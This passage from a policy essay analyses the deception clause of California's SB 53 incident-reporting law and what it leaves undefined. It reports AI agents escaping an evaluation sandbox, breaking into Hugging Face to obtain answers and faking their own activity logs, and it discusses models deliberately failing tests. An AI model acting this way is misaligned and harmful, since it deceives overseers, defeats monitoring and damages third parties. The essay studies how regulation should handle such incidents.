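Legislators have to make the same choices, and they can't revise a draft as easily as an auditor can. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds of incident, and one of them is about deception. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it has four elements:

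- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its own developer.
- It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.
- This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- The manner in which it happens shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The table shows how far this settles the parameters of a dispositional definition.

| Parameter | What the clause fixes | What it leaves open |
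|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | Deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring | What makes a technique deceptive, and whether a failed attempt counts |
| Range of circumstances | Everything except one kind of evaluation, with internal use included | Which evaluations are "designed to elicit this behavior" |
| What is held fixed | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | How much of the software around the model counts as part of it |
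| Required proportion | Apparently a single occurrence | Little |
| Weights | None needed for a single occurrence | Nothing |
| Seriousness | "Catastrophic risk" involves over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | How large an increase is "material" |

Some of these choices settle cases that were awkward elsewhere. The original Fable arrangement would not count, because Anthropic built it and the people who weren't told were customers. System B would not count either if its developer told it to fail, because it would not have been acting against its developer. The proportion is nearly settled too. The clause must be about acts, because developers have to report an incident within days of discovering it and give its date. Only a very literal reading makes the *model* the incident ("a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques"), which could suggest a habit.

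The definitions section of SB 53 covers "property" and "model weight" but not "deceptive techniques", "controls", "monitoring" or "evaluation". A developer could therefore follow Park and colleagues and ask whether the model regularly produces false beliefs to achieve some end, or could insist on evidence that it was trying to mislead someone.

The exception for evaluations is also unclear. It presumably exists so that researchers who try to provoke deception needn't report every success. A model that deliberately failed a contest for detecting sandbagging would fall under the exception, but one that deliberately failed an ordinary chemistry test apparently wouldn't, because the testers designed it to measure knowledge. However, the San Francisco news site Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside "an evaluation", without specifying the evaluation's purpose. On that reading,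 both failures would be exempt.

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from their closed environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the incident against each element of the clause. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but might also just have used every available means of solving the task. The evaluation arguably wasn't designed to elicit this behaviour, since it was meant to test hacking in a controlled environment, not attacks on a real company. They found the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because nobody had been hurt and the financial harm was limited.

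On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. In its account, Mission Local doesn't identify which element the incident failed to meet. It also describes a report from later that month, in which the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are fairly strong evidence of deception, but the office could still have been right, because an incident has to meet every element to be reportable.

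In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company developed models that "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The two parts of the state government don't necessarily disagree about whether the models were deceptive. The complaint is about public nuisance and describes OpenAI's models in general, whereas the office was applying a clause with several further conditions. If we drop the word "deceptive", it isn't clear that they disagree about anything the agents did.

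The clause is easier to judge by its purpose. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI's risks so that later policies can be better. But a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone until somebody investigates. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on the answer, even though reports are supposed to help find it. They would make deception a sufficient but not a necessary condition for reporting, and would let officials refine the rules as they learn more. This resembles Carnap's advice to settle some cases now and add rules for others later.

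A reporting rule could also use a trigger that developers can check from their own records, such as a false or missing entry in a monitoring log caused by a model's actions. This would catch some harmless faults, but that seems tolerable because the required report is little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A law that punished anyone for such incidents would need a narrower definition.

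SB 53 provides for a yearly review of definitions, starting by January 2027. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply, but not "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois have since defined that term in the same way, so repairing the clause everywhere would mean amending three states' laws.
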